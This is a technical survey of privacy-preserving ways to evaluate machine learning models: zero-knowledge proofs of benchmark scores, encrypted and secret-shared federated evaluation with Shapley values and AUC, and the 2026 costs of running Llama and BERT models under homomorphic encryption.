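A list of labels shows how common each class is, even if the images stay hidden. Suppose 90 percent of a hidden set of medical scans have the label "healthy". A developer who knows this before committing to a model could submit one that always answers "healthy", and it would score 90 percent. The developer could also do this less obviously, with a model that favours the common class in doubtful cases. The proof would be valid in both cases, because the developer really ran the committed model. Publishing the labels only after the developer commits to a model would prevent this in the first test.

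Labels reveal more in other kinds of benchmark. The label of a mathematics problem is its answer, so publishing the labels would reveal the answers and might let people guess some of the questions. Encrypting the labels would avoid both problems, but someone would have to either do the comparison with the predictions under encryption or hold the key to decrypt the labels.

### What the proof establishes

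A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Weng and colleagues used zk-SNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that a party produces once and anyone can then check without contacting that party. The developer proves that it ran the committed first part of the model on the committed encrypted images. The service provider proves that it ran the committed second part and obtained the published predictions. Since the predictions and labels are public, anyone can recompute the score.

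Such proofs turn a computation into an equation between polynomials, which the verifier checks at a random point. For example, (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2) equals *x*² + 3*x* + 2, and at *x* = 10 both sides give 132. If a cheat claimed the product was *x*² + 3*x* + 3, the right side would give 133. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so a cheat who doesn't know the point in advance will almost certainly fail.

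The same trick makes it feasible to prove computations on ciphertexts, which in this scheme consist of polynomials with 4,096 coefficients. The developer evaluates each polynomial at one random point and proves the computation on the resulting numbers. Weng and colleagues put the chance that a false result passes this step at 4,096 in 2¹⁰⁹, or about one in 10²⁹.

A further proof has to show that the second part started from the output of the first. This is hard because the first part's output is encrypted and the service provider's input to the second part is not. The proof would have to cover the re-encryption and decryption in between, which the paper's formal statements for the two parts leave out. Without it, the service provider could decrypt one set of values and run the model on another.

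The proofs don't show that the labels are correct, that the images are a fair test or that the developer hadn't already seen the images. They also don't show that the buyer will receive the committed model, although the buyer could check this with another proof.

### A batch of convolutions as one matrix multiplication

Convolutional layers account for most of the work in producing the proofs. At each position of a filter on the image, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A standard zk-SNARK uses a separate gate for each multiplication, and the proving time grows with the number of gates. Applying five 5-by-5 filters to 1,000 MNIST images takes 72 million multiplications, but the standard system could handle only about 10 million in one proof.

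Weng and colleagues rearranged the whole batch into a single multiplication of two matrices. For example, suppose an image has 3 by 3 pixels, numbered 1 to 9 row by row, and a filter has the weights *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below. The filter fits in four positions. Each position becomes one row of a matrix, with each weight in the column for the pixel it covers and zeros elsewhere.

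| Filter position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* | *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* | *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* | *d* | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* | *d* |

Multiplying this matrix by the column of nine pixels gives the four outputs. Each additional image adds a column to the pixel matrix, and each additional filter adds four rows to the filter matrix. The actual system arranges the pixels a little differently and pads both matrices with zeros to make them square.

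The researchers then used a type of proof whose gates take whole matrices as inputs, so the entire batch needs only one gate. Checking the gate amounts to multiplying every entry of the claimed product by a random number, adding up the results and comparing the sum with the total computed from the two original matrices. A wrong entry would almost certainly change the sum.

### Measured speed and missing accuracy figures

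In the paper's main results, this method produced proofs 13.9 times faster than the standard one and completed setup 17.6 times faster. Setup is a one-time step that generates public parameters for the proofs. The standard method was Groth16, a widely used zk-SNARK, with a separate gate for each multiplication. Both figures come from multiplying two 200-by-200 matrices of random whole numbers between 0 and 10, not from running a neural network. The public parameters were also about 200 times smaller.

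In the paper's appendix, verifying a proof took 215.8 seconds with the new method, nearly 5,000 times as long as the 0.044 seconds Groth16 took at the same matrix size. A Groth16 proof is always 1,019 bits, while the new method's proofs grow with the matrix, at about 255 bits per entry.

The tests on real images used unencrypted pixel values. For one convolutional layer applied to 1,000 MNIST images, the proof took up about 360 megabytes and checking it took about 15 hours. An ordinary processor can run that layer on the same number of MNIST images in less than a second. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on a different computer, checking took more than four days. For the ReLU step on the MNIST matrix, the researchers used standard proofs, which took 24 minutes to produce and 15 seconds to check.

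The platform's computers check each proof once for everybody, so buyers don't have to spend those hours themselves. Buyers then rely on most of those computers being honest. Weng and colleagues suggest reducing the checking time by proving only a random sample of the entries, but they don't say how large the sample would have to be.

The encrypted run is also slow. With the split after the first fully connected layer and its activation function, 100 images took 12,687 seconds, or 127 seconds each. Ten images took a tenth as long as 100, so larger batches did not reduce the time per image. At this rate the MNIST test set would take about 15 days, compared with 12.5 minutes for the smaller CryptoNets network, which uses packed ciphertexts.

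Weng and colleagues timed these components separately but did not report the total time for a complete test or the accuracy. The system rounds the numbers to 8 bits and replaces ReLU in the first part of the network, so a valid proof would certify the score of an altered network.

### Later proofs of test scores

Later systems have mostly used proofs without encryption, which makes them faster but exposes the test questions. A zero-knowledge proof hides secrets from the people who check it, while the party that produces it normally works with readable data. *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, hides the weights from verifiers, but the company running the model still sees each prompt. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) uses pvCNN as an example of combining encryption for the data with a proof for the result.

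South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, address the case where the test data is public and only the weights are secret. The model owner runs the model on every test sample and produces a proof for each answer. Each proof contains a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. The owner can publish all the proofs, which reveals the individual answers, or combine them into a single proof that reveals only the accuracy. A customer who later suspects the owner has switched models can pick an answer and demand a proof with the same hash.

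The method works with many types of model, but proving time rises quickly with model size. One proof took 3.1 seconds for a convolutional network with 19,800 parameters, so 10,000 test images would take about 8.6 hours. A proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and a language model needs one proof for each token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. Verification took less than three seconds in every case.

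These proofs don't prevent contamination. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could overfit a model to the benchmark and still pass every check. They also discuss private benchmarks, where the proof would contain a hash of the test data instead of the data. This would hide the questions from the public, but whoever runs the model would still need to read them.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents tailoring by having the model owner commit to the weights before an auditor reveals the test texts. The owner then proves the model's score on them, for instance how well it predicts each next word. Because the owner can't adapt the committed model to the texts, a first test needs no encryption. But the owner can train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new texts every time. Testers who encrypt their images could reuse them, provided the intermediate values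 don't leak.

For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic numbers rather than timing a complete proof.

*P4Bench*, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, publishes the problems and keeps the answers secret. A company that has solved a problem submits a proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. The two types of task are both hard to solve and easy to check. In Boolean satisfiability, the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In the discrete logarithm problem, it has to find an unknown exponent, such as the *x* for which 3^*x* leaves a remainder of 13 when divided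 by 17. The answer is 4, since 3⁴ is 81. According to Zhao and colleagues, the tasks distinguish well between leading language models.

A model cannot memorise the answer key from the web because none is published. A company could still solve the public problems with ordinary software and train its model on the solutions. It could also submit the software's answers as the model's, because the proof shows only that an answer is correct. The approach works only for problems whose answers a short program can check, which excludes most questions in ordinary language.

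| System | Who can read the questions | Who can read the answer key | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | The tester, and anyone who can invert the intermediate values | Everyone | The developer; the service provider has the second part |
| South and colleagues | Everyone | Everyone | The model owner |
| Liang and colleagues | The auditor at first, then also the model owner and anyone who checks the proof | The same people as for the questions | The model owner |
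| Zhao and colleagues | Everyone | Nobody, except those who have solved the problem | The model owner |

Proofs for language models have become much faster since 2024. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) can prove complete answers from GPT-2, a small language model, at about 174 tokens per minute, and from Gemma 3, a newer one, at about 86. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the Gemma 3 rate, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 200-token answers would take about 39 hours to prove. Spread over several machines, the system reached 1,855 tokens per minute. It proves computations on readable text, so a data provider who also wants to hide the questions would need to add encryption or another form of protection.

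## Encrypted testing among several organisations: HESV, SecSV and encrypted AUC

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Suppose five hospitals want a model that diagnoses a disease. Each hospital, called a client, trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends it to a central server. The server averages the copies into a shared model and returns it for the next round. Because a client's copy can reveal details of its training data, in some systems the clients encrypt their copies before sending them, and the server averages the ciphertexts.

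The hospitals also hold test data, which they can't pool either. The server must score the models on this data without being allowed to read the models or the samples. The clients both provide the data and own the models.

### Why dividing the credit takes so many tests

Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied such tests as a way of measuring how much each client contributes, for instance to decide payments. They used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average improvement a client brings when it joins a group of the others, taken over every order in which the clients could join. For client *i* among *n* clients, it is

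φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)),

where the sum runs over every group *S* that excludes *i*, and *v* is the accuracy of a group's model.

Suppose the starting model is 50 percent accurate. Hospital A's data raises this to 70 percent, hospital B's to 60, and both together to 76. A adds 20 points if it joins first and 16 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 18. B adds 10 or 6, so its value is 8. The two values add up to the total gain of 26 points.

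The original Shapley value would require training a separate model for every group of clients. Zheng and colleagues chose a variant that averages the clients' existing copies of the model in each round and adds up the results over all rounds. This avoids the retraining, but the server still has to test every group. Five clients form 31 groups, so ten rounds require 310 model tests. With ten clients, each round would require 1,023.

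### HESV: encrypted models and encrypted samples

HESV, the simpler of the two protocols in the paper, needs one server and works as follows:

1. One client generates the keys and shares them, including the secret key, with the other clients. The server never receives the secret key.
2. Each client encrypts its copies of the model, its test samples and its labels, and uploads them.
3. For each group, the server averages the encrypted copies and computes the first layer of the resulting model on the encrypted samples.
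4. The server sends the encrypted output to a client, which decrypts it, applies the activation function, encrypts the result and sends it back for the next layer.
5. After the last layer, a client picks the highest score for each sample and returns the predicted class in encrypted form.
6. The server subtracts the predictions from the encrypted labels. Another client decrypts the differences and reports how many are zero, apart from the small errors of CKKS.

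Sending each layer's output to the clients for decryption allows an exact ReLU and needs no bootstrapping, but the clients have to stay online and they see intermediate values. CryptoNets and its 2014 precursor were designed to avoid this approach.

The slow part is multiplying encrypted weights by encrypted samples, which CryptoNets avoided by leaving the weights unencrypted. HE multiplies two ciphertexts only slot by slot, so multiplying (2, 3) by (4, 5) gives (8, 15). To get the sum, 23, the server needs a rotation that lines up the two products so it can add them. For whole matrices, the standard method packs each matrix into a square inside one ciphertext and uses rotations to combine the products.

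The ciphertexts in these experiments have 2,048 slots, and the largest square matrix that fits in one is 45 by 45. A layer with more than 45 inputs is too large for the standard method. Using several ciphertexts doesn't solve the problem directly because a rotation can't move a number from one ciphertext to another. HESV cuts large matrices into blocks, multiplies the blocks separately and adds the results. A layer with 300 inputs needs seven blocks. This removes the fixed limit, but the amount of computation grows with the number of weights. Each ciphertext can also hold at most 45 samples, all from the same client.

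### SecSV: samples split between two servers

SecSV still encrypts the models but protects the samples with additive secret sharing, which splits a number into two random-looking shares. Suppose a pixel has the value 5 and all arithmetic wraps around at 17. The client sends a random number, say 12, to one server and 10 to the other, because 12 + 10 = 22, which wraps around to 5. Neither server learns anything about the pixel from its share alone.

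Each server multiplies its share by the encrypted weights. If a weight is 2, the servers get encryptions of 24 and 20. Their sum is 44, which wraps around to 10, or 2 × 5. A client decrypts this sum, applies the activation function and splits the result into new shares for the next layer.

The shares are unencrypted, so the servers never need to multiply two ciphertexts. The servers can also combine samples from different clients in one batch. Zheng and colleagues also arranged the matrices in a new way that needs no rotations. When the weights were encrypted and the shares were not, this arrangement made the encrypted computation 2.9 to 11.4 times faster per sample than HESV's arrangement did.

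The two servers must not collude, because together they could add the shares and read every sample. HESV avoids this risk, but its clients all hold the same secret key, so a single client that colludes with the server can expose everyone's test data. Zheng and colleagues assume that all parties are honest but curious and that none collude.

### SampleSkip: leaving out predictable samples

SampleSkip reduces the number of samples the servers have to test. If two models both classify a sample correctly, SampleSkip counts it as correct for their average without testing it. Zheng and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the average always classifies such samples correctly. For example, if one model gives the correct class a score of 5 and a wrong class 3, and the other gives them 4 and 1, the averages are 4.5 and 2, so the correct class still scores higher.

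In a network with several layers, averaging the weights doesn't average the scores, so SampleSkip can make mistakes. A mistake always counts a wrong answer as correct. In the experiments, SampleSkip wrongly skipped a tiny portion of the samples for the two nonlinear networks and none for the linear classifiers.

The table shows the time to compute all contributions for five clients over ten rounds on a 16-core workstation. AG News contains news articles in four classes, and Bank contains customer records for predicting who will open a deposit account. The miRNA task is to predict whether a small RNA molecule targets a given gene transcript. The times without protection and the times with SampleSkip were calculated from the reported speed ratios.

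| Test data | Model | No protection | HESV | SecSV | SecSV with SampleSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 7,600 samples | Linear | 2.6 min | 73 min | 18 min | 10 min |
| Bank, 10,000 samples | Linear | 3.6 min | 49 min | 2.3 min | 1.3 min |
| MNIST, 10,000 samples | Three-layer CNN | 17 min | 76 h | 11 h | 3 h |
| miRNA, 3,312 samples | Small recurrent network | 2.4 h | 114 h | 21 h | 9.7 h |

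With SampleSkip, SecSV was 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as HESV. The error, the distance between the computed and exact lists of contributions, was about 0.001 for the linear models, 0.006 for MNIST and 0.018 for the recurrent network. On this scale, 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy.

The unprotected version can't have been well optimised, since it took longer than SecSV on the Bank data. Comparing the protocols with it therefore understates how much encryption slows the computation. Zheng and colleagues also tried splitting both the models and the samples into shares, without encrypting either. This took 44 hours on MNIST, most of it spent generating shares. On the recurrent network it was twice as fast as SecSV without SampleSkip, but rounding errors built up from layer to layer and made the contributions useless, with an error of 1.87.

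An ordinary benchmark needs far fewer tests. Dividing the MNIST times by 310 gives about 15 minutes for HESV to test one model on 10,000 images, and about 2 minutes for SecSV. CryptoNets needed 12.5 minutes in 2016, on older hardware and with unencrypted weights, but without help from the data provider between layers. SampleSkip would not speed up a benchmark of unrelated models, because none of them is an average of the others.

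In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of models instead. Their contribution scores use only the starting model, the full average, each client's copy alone and the average without each client. For ten clients, that is 22 models per round rather than 1,024. On three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, the scores approximated the Shapley value better than the usual shortcut of removing one client at a time. But every client needs a copy of a common test set, so the method doesn't keep test samples secret from the clients.

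### What the clients can learn from the intermediate values

In both protocols, a client decrypts each layer's output for someone else's samples. As with pvCNN, these values may be enough to reconstruct the samples. Zheng and colleagues assume in their security proof that nobody can work out a layer's inputs or weights from its output. They also require that the client decrypting a layer's output doesn't own the model under test.

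The average of all the copies cannot meet that requirement, whichever client is chosen, because every client receives the averaged model at the start of the next round. The first layer of the MNIST network turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so a client who knows the weights and decrypts this output gets 256 linear equations about each image. The weights change from round to round, so decrypting the output for the same image in four rounds gives the client 1,024 equations for 784 unknown pixels, which may be enough to solve for the image.

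The paper mentions computing the activation functions with garbled circuits as a possible defence. These circuits let two parties evaluate a function jointly without seeing its inputs. The reported times don't include this step.

### AUC from counts of true and false positives

Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare, because a model that always predicts the common class is usually right. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is often used instead. It applies to models that give each sample a score and classify it as positive if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

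At each threshold, the true positives (TP) are the positive samples the model classifies as positive, and the false positives (FP) are the negative samples it classifies as positive. The true positive rate is TP divided by the number of positive samples *P*, and the false positive rate is FP divided by the number of negative samples *N*. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

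With a limited number of thresholds, the area is a sum of trapezoids:

AUC = Σ (TPR*ₖ* + TPR*ₖ*₋₁)(FPR*ₖ* − FPR*ₖ*₋₁) / 2.

This requires a division for every rate, and CKKS has no division. But all the true positive rates have the same denominator, *P*, and all the false positive rates have *N*, so both can move outside the sum:

AUC = Σ (TP*ₖ* + TP*ₖ*₋₁)(FP*ₖ* − FP*ₖ*₋₁) / (2*PN*).

A single division is now enough, and it can be done after decryption. Suppose two hospitals use the thresholds 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and the counts start from zero.

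| Threshold | Hospital A: TP, FP | Hospital B: TP, FP | Total: TP, FP | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2, 0 | 4, 1 | 6, 1 | (6 + 0) × (1 − 0) = 6 |
| 0.5 | 3, 1 | 5, 2 | 8, 3 | (8 + 6) × (3 − 1) = 28 |
| 0 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 | (10 + 8) × (10 − 3) = 126 |

At a threshold of 0 the model classifies everything as positive, so the last row gives *P* = 10 and *N* = 10. The terms add up to 160, and the AUC is 160 / 200 = 0.8.

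In the encrypted version, each hospital runs the shared model on its own unencrypted samples and counts the true and false positives. It then encrypts the sums and differences that the formula needs. At the threshold of 0.5, hospital A encrypts 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 − 0 = 1, and hospital B encrypts 9 and 1. The server adds the ciphertexts to get encryptions of 14 and 2, multiplies these to get an encryption of 28, and does the same for the other thresholds. It returns the encrypted numerator and denominator to the hospitals, which hold the secret key.

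The denominator alone could reveal how many positive and negative samples the other hospital has. The server therefore combines the numerator and denominator with random numbers *c* and *d*. With *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, it returns encryptions of 2 × 160 + 3 × 200 = 920 and 2 × 200 = 400, along with the ratio 3/2. The hospitals decrypt the two values and compute 920 / 400 − 1.5 = 0.8 without seeing 160 or 200.

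The server's work doesn't depend on the number of test samples, because it receives only counts. With 100 clients and 100 thresholds, it needs 0.68 seconds on one processor core. A version that protects against a malicious server takes about twice as long. The clients have the server run the computation twice, with the counts masked and shuffled differently each time, and accept the result only if both runs agree. This check doesn't stop a client from submitting false counts.

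*P*, *N* and the AUC are still secret from the server. *ppAURORA* (2021), an earlier system, computes the exact AUC without thresholds by having three parties sort the prediction scores under secure computation.

### Noise added to the counts

*DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) protects the counts with noise instead of encryption. Each client adds random noise to its counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at every threshold, and the server computes the AUC from the noisy totals. The noise affects only these counts, so the model still runs on the original samples and its predictions don't change.

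The table compares the two methods with 100 thresholds, on samples from Criteo (a dataset of advertising clicks) divided among 15 clients. The noisy results are averages over 100 runs, with the standard deviation after the ±.

| Test samples | True AUC | Encrypted counts | Noisy counts, ε = 1 | Noisy counts, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7654 | 0.7644 | 192 ± 1,840 | 29.7 ± 179 |
| 1,000 | 0.7525 | 0.7524 | 42 ± 1,757 | 2.8 ± 13.0 |
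| 10,000 | 0.7462 | 0.7463 | −8.7 ± 113 | 0.741 ± 0.107 |
| 458,407 | 0.7454 | 0.7454 | 0.749 ± 0.019 | 0.746 ± 0.002 |

Most of the noisy AUCs on small test sets are meaningless because they fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1. This happens because the noise stays the same size however few samples there are. Sun and colleagues divide the total ε equally among four counts at each threshold, so with 100 thresholds and ε = 1, each count gets only 0.0025. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 566 per count, or about 2,200 after the server adds up 15 clients. In the full test set, which has 117,317 positive samples, this is an error of about 2 percent. With 100 samples, the noise is far larger than the counts, and dividing by a noisy total that happens to be near zero produces enormous values. Adding thresholds increases the noise, but generally makes the encrypted result more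 precise.

Newer methods need much less noise. In *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, Xu and Cormode (2025) have each client sort its prediction scores into bins and add a small share of the noise to each bin. A secure aggregation protocol then reveals only the sum of the clients' numbers, so the combined noise only has to be as large as a single trusted party would add. At ε = 1 and about 100 points on the curve, its scale is 9 per bin in total, compared with 400 per count for each client in the *DPAUC* experiment above.

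On datasets of 33,000 to 581,000 records, the error stayed low even at ε of 1 or less, and aggregation took each client about 1.5 seconds. The error from noise is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so it would still be a problem with a test set of 100. Xu and Cormode's method usually produced more accurate curves than the one in *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2025), which uses evenly spaced thresholds, although the 2025 method could be better with fewer than 100 points.

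One advantage of noise over encryption is that it also limits what people can infer from the published result. Sun and colleagues describe an attack in which someone who knows most of the test data tries each possible value of an unknown label and checks which one reproduces the published ROC curve. Encrypting the counts doesn't prevent this if the clients publish the exact curve.

### Encrypting counts or encrypting samples

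Encrypting counts is fast because the slow part, running the model, is done on unencrypted data. But the data provider has to run the model itself, so it needs the weights. In federated learning it already has them, but a company that wants to keep its model secret would not hand them over. A single data provider with the weights could test the model without any encryption, so encrypted counts are useful mainly when several data providers want a joint score without revealing their separate results.

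HESV and SecSV let a data provider submit samples for testing on a model whose weights it has never seen. Both require an encrypted computation for every layer and every sample, so testing a three-layer network on MNIST takes minutes, while combining the counts of 100 organisations takes less than a second.

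## Encrypted language models: what a benchmark run costs in 2026

The encrypted models described so far classify images or short records. Most benchmarks now test language models, which have billions of parameters and often answer in free text. In 2026, several research groups timed models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on encrypted prompts. The fastest takes about a minute and a half on one GPU to process a 128-token prompt (roughly 100 words).

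### A transformer under CKKS

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table to get a list of numbers. Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

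*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, a system that runs Llama-3-8B with a typical division of work. The evaluator keeps the weights unencrypted, while everything it computes from the prompt stays encrypted. The data provider splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their embeddings and encrypts them. The lookup requires the model's embedding table, which holds about 525 million numbers. Even an owner who wants to keep all the weights secret would have to share this table with the data provider.

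In the table, *X* is the encrypted token lists, with one row per token. *A*, *B*, *C*, *O*, *G*, *U* and *D* are unencrypted weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

| Step in each layer | Formula | What the evaluator computes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, before attention and again before the feed-forward step | *x* / √mean(*x*²) | Squares of ciphertexts and a polynomial for 1/√ |
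| Queries, keys and values | *Q* = *XA*, *K* = *XB*, *V* = *XC* | Ciphertexts times weights |
| Attention scores | *S* = *QK*ᵀ, times a constant | Products of two ciphertexts |
| Softmax | *P* = softmax(*S*) | Polynomials and repeated squaring |
| Weighted sum and output | (*PV*)*O* | Products of two ciphertexts, then ciphertexts times weights |
| Feed-forward | (SiLU(*XG*) ⊙ *XU*)*D* | Ciphertexts times weights, a polynomial for SiLU and one product of two ciphertexts |

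The attention scores measure how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which the model uses as weights to average the values. In each of the products *QK*ᵀ and *PV*, both factors depend on the prompt, so both are encrypted.

Multiplying two ciphertexts is slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a weight, but the weight matrices are so large that products with weights take more of the total time. In the first layer of Llama-3-8B, Themis took 5.3 seconds for products with weights and 0.8 seconds for products of two ciphertexts. The evaluator also has to convert the weights into the polynomial form that CKKS uses. When Fan and colleagues adapted the data layout of an earlier system, THOR, to Llama, this conversion took 30 of the 41 seconds needed for the layer's products with weights. Themis reuses each converted weight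 for several ciphertexts, which cut the conversion time to about one second.

### Polynomials for softmax, normalisation and SiLU

CKKS cannot compute a square root, a division or an exponential directly. Normalisation needs one polynomial, for the inverse square root. SiLU, which is *x* / (1 + e^−*x*), also needs one. Softmax is harder because the exponential grows so quickly:

softmax(*x*)*ᵢ* = e^*xᵢ* / Σ e^*xⱼ*.

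Fan and colleagues use a method by Cho and others that first shrinks the scores and then undoes the shrinking:

1. The evaluator subtracts a fixed estimate of the highest possible score from all the scores. This doesn't change the softmax, and it makes every score zero or negative.
2. It divides the scores by 2^*k*, usually 4, and applies a polynomial for the exponential on the resulting short interval.
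3. It squares the results and rescales them to add up to 1, and does this *k* times. Each round has the same effect as doubling the scores.

For example, halving the scores 2 and 0 gives 1 and 0, whose softmax is 0.731 and 0.269. The squares of these values are 0.534 and 0.072, which add up to 0.607. Dividing the squares by this sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax of the original scores. The division again needs a polynomial for the inverse square root, but only once per row of scores, so the evaluator can pack the sums into a few ciphertexts. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two rounds of squaring and dividing, and the last layer needs five.

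The amount of computation each polynomial needs depends mainly on the length of the interval it has to cover. Fan and colleagues cite a standard bound under which a degree proportional to that length is enough for a fixed error. A polynomial of degree *d* has a depth of about log₂(*d* + 1) levels and needs a number of ciphertext multiplications proportional to √*d*. An interval four times as long may therefore require four times the degree, two more levels and twice as many multiplications.

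### Outliers and bootstrapping

Language models produce a few values that are far larger than the rest. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured inputs to normalisation as large as 2,244 in Llama models. A ciphertext operation applies the same computation to every slot, so a single outlier can force the evaluator to use a high-degree polynomial for thousands of ordinary values.

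Some outliers arise when the model processes certain special tokens for the first time. Park and colleagues put a short fixed prefix containing such tokens before every prompt. The prefix contains nothing secret, so the evaluator can process it once, without encryption, and reuse the result. Adding the prefix reduced the largest normalisation input from 2,244 to 7.65 and the largest SiLU input from 23 to 11, though the largest softmax input fell only from 39 to 33.

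Other outliers keep appearing in the same few positions of the token lists. Multiplying the lists by a rotation matrix spreads each outlier over all the positions. For example, a rotation can turn (0, 0, 0, 10) into (5, −5, −5, 5), which halves the largest value. The model owner can build the rotations into the weights in advance without changing the model's answers, so the encrypted run needs no additional operations.

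Outliers also affect bootstrapping, which is accurate only for values between −1 and 1. The evaluator divides each value by the largest one it expects, bootstraps the ciphertext, then multiplies by the same number. This also multiplies the error, so with an expected maximum of 8, three bits of precision are lost. Themis bootstraps between layers and at several points within them, including the softmax normalisation. In a typical layer, bootstrapping took 2.3 of the 11.1 seconds.

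### Published times from 2025 to November 2026

THOR (Moon, Yoo, Jiang and Kim, 2025) ran BERT-Base on an encrypted input in 602 seconds. BERT-Base is an older and much smaller language model that classifies text but doesn't write it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's published implementation through a compiler that plans the work for graphics processors. The compiled version took 24.6 seconds on an A100, the type of processor THOR used, and 15.0 seconds on a newer H100.

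The first version of Park and colleagues' paper, from January 2026, reports that Llama-2-7B takes 85 seconds to process a prompt and 33 seconds to generate each token on eight RTX 4090 gaming cards. The prompt has 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128 are encrypted. The researchers calculated these times by timing one layer and multiplying by the model's 32 layers.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, February 2026) estimates 1.61 minutes per generated token for Llama-3-8B on one A100, based on adding up the times of separate modules. The converted weights need hundreds of gigabytes, several times the card's 80 gigabytes of memory, so a real run would also have to load or convert weights as it went.

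In September, Themis ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B in sequence on one H100, taking 366.4 seconds for 128 tokens. The same run took 1,652 seconds with THOR's layout. In November, You and colleagues reduced the time on one H100 to 94.5 seconds. They had to reimplement a later version of Park and colleagues' method from its description because the code was not public.

| System | Model | Encrypted input | Hardware | Time | What the time leaves out |
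|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base | 128 tokens | One A100 | 602 s | Writing text, which BERT doesn't do |
| Park and colleagues, first version | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per new token | Choosing the next token |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 64-token prompt, 512 tokens with the answer | One A100 | 97 s per new token | Any delay between modules |
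| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s | The data provider's steps, the vocabulary scores and writing an answer |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens after a public prefix of two | One H100 | 94.5 s | Writing an answer |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | The same | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | Writing an answer |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | As in THOR | One H100 | 15.0 s | Preparing the program and weights |

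Most of these rows do not show how much one method improved on another, because the models, processors and encrypted lengths differ. The fairest comparisons come from one group running two methods on the same hardware, as Fan and colleagues did when they measured 1,652 and 366.4 seconds.

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed encrypted language models in *SoK* and found that only 20 percent of the implementations they examined both encrypted the whole prompt and ran a standard model without retraining or changing it. A benchmark must meet both conditions to test the original model and keep the questions secret.

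### A test with one pass per question

A multiple-choice question can take only one pass through the model. The prompt ends with the answer options and a request for a letter. The data provider then decrypts the scores for the next token and checks whether A, B, C or D has the highest. LAMBADA, a public benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, also needs only one pass per passage if that word is a single token. Its test set has 5,153 passages. At 94.5 seconds each, they would take about 135 hours on one H100, or nearly six days. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $400. At Themis's speed, it would take 22 days.

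An evaluator with eight H100s should give each card its own prompts, which takes about 17 hours for the full run. Splitting every prompt across all eight cards takes 25.3 seconds per prompt, or 36 hours in total. Splitting gives a single user a faster answer, but the cards spend part of their time exchanging data and waiting for each other.

Smaller models take less time. SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, has 1,821 test sentences. BERT-Base takes 15.0 seconds per sentence on one H100, so the full test takes about 7.6 hours. At THOR's original speed, it would take nearly 13 days.

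Batching can reduce this further, as it did for CryptoNets. In *Terrazzo*, Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) process 256 inputs together and report 7.04 seconds per input on one RTX 5090, a gaming card. The method of You and colleagues takes 17.8 seconds per input on the same card. The 1,821 sentences need eight batches, the last mostly empty. If that batch takes as long as a full one, the test takes four hours. On an A100, however, batching was slower, at 29.98 seconds per input against 24.6 without it.

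To process a prompt without encryption, Llama-3-8B has to read about 16 gigabytes of weights from memory at least once, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. A 128-token prompt takes little longer than that, so all 5,153 prompts would take around half a minute. By this estimate, the encrypted run is roughly 20,000 times slower. Al Badawi and colleagues also found a gap of about four orders of magnitude.

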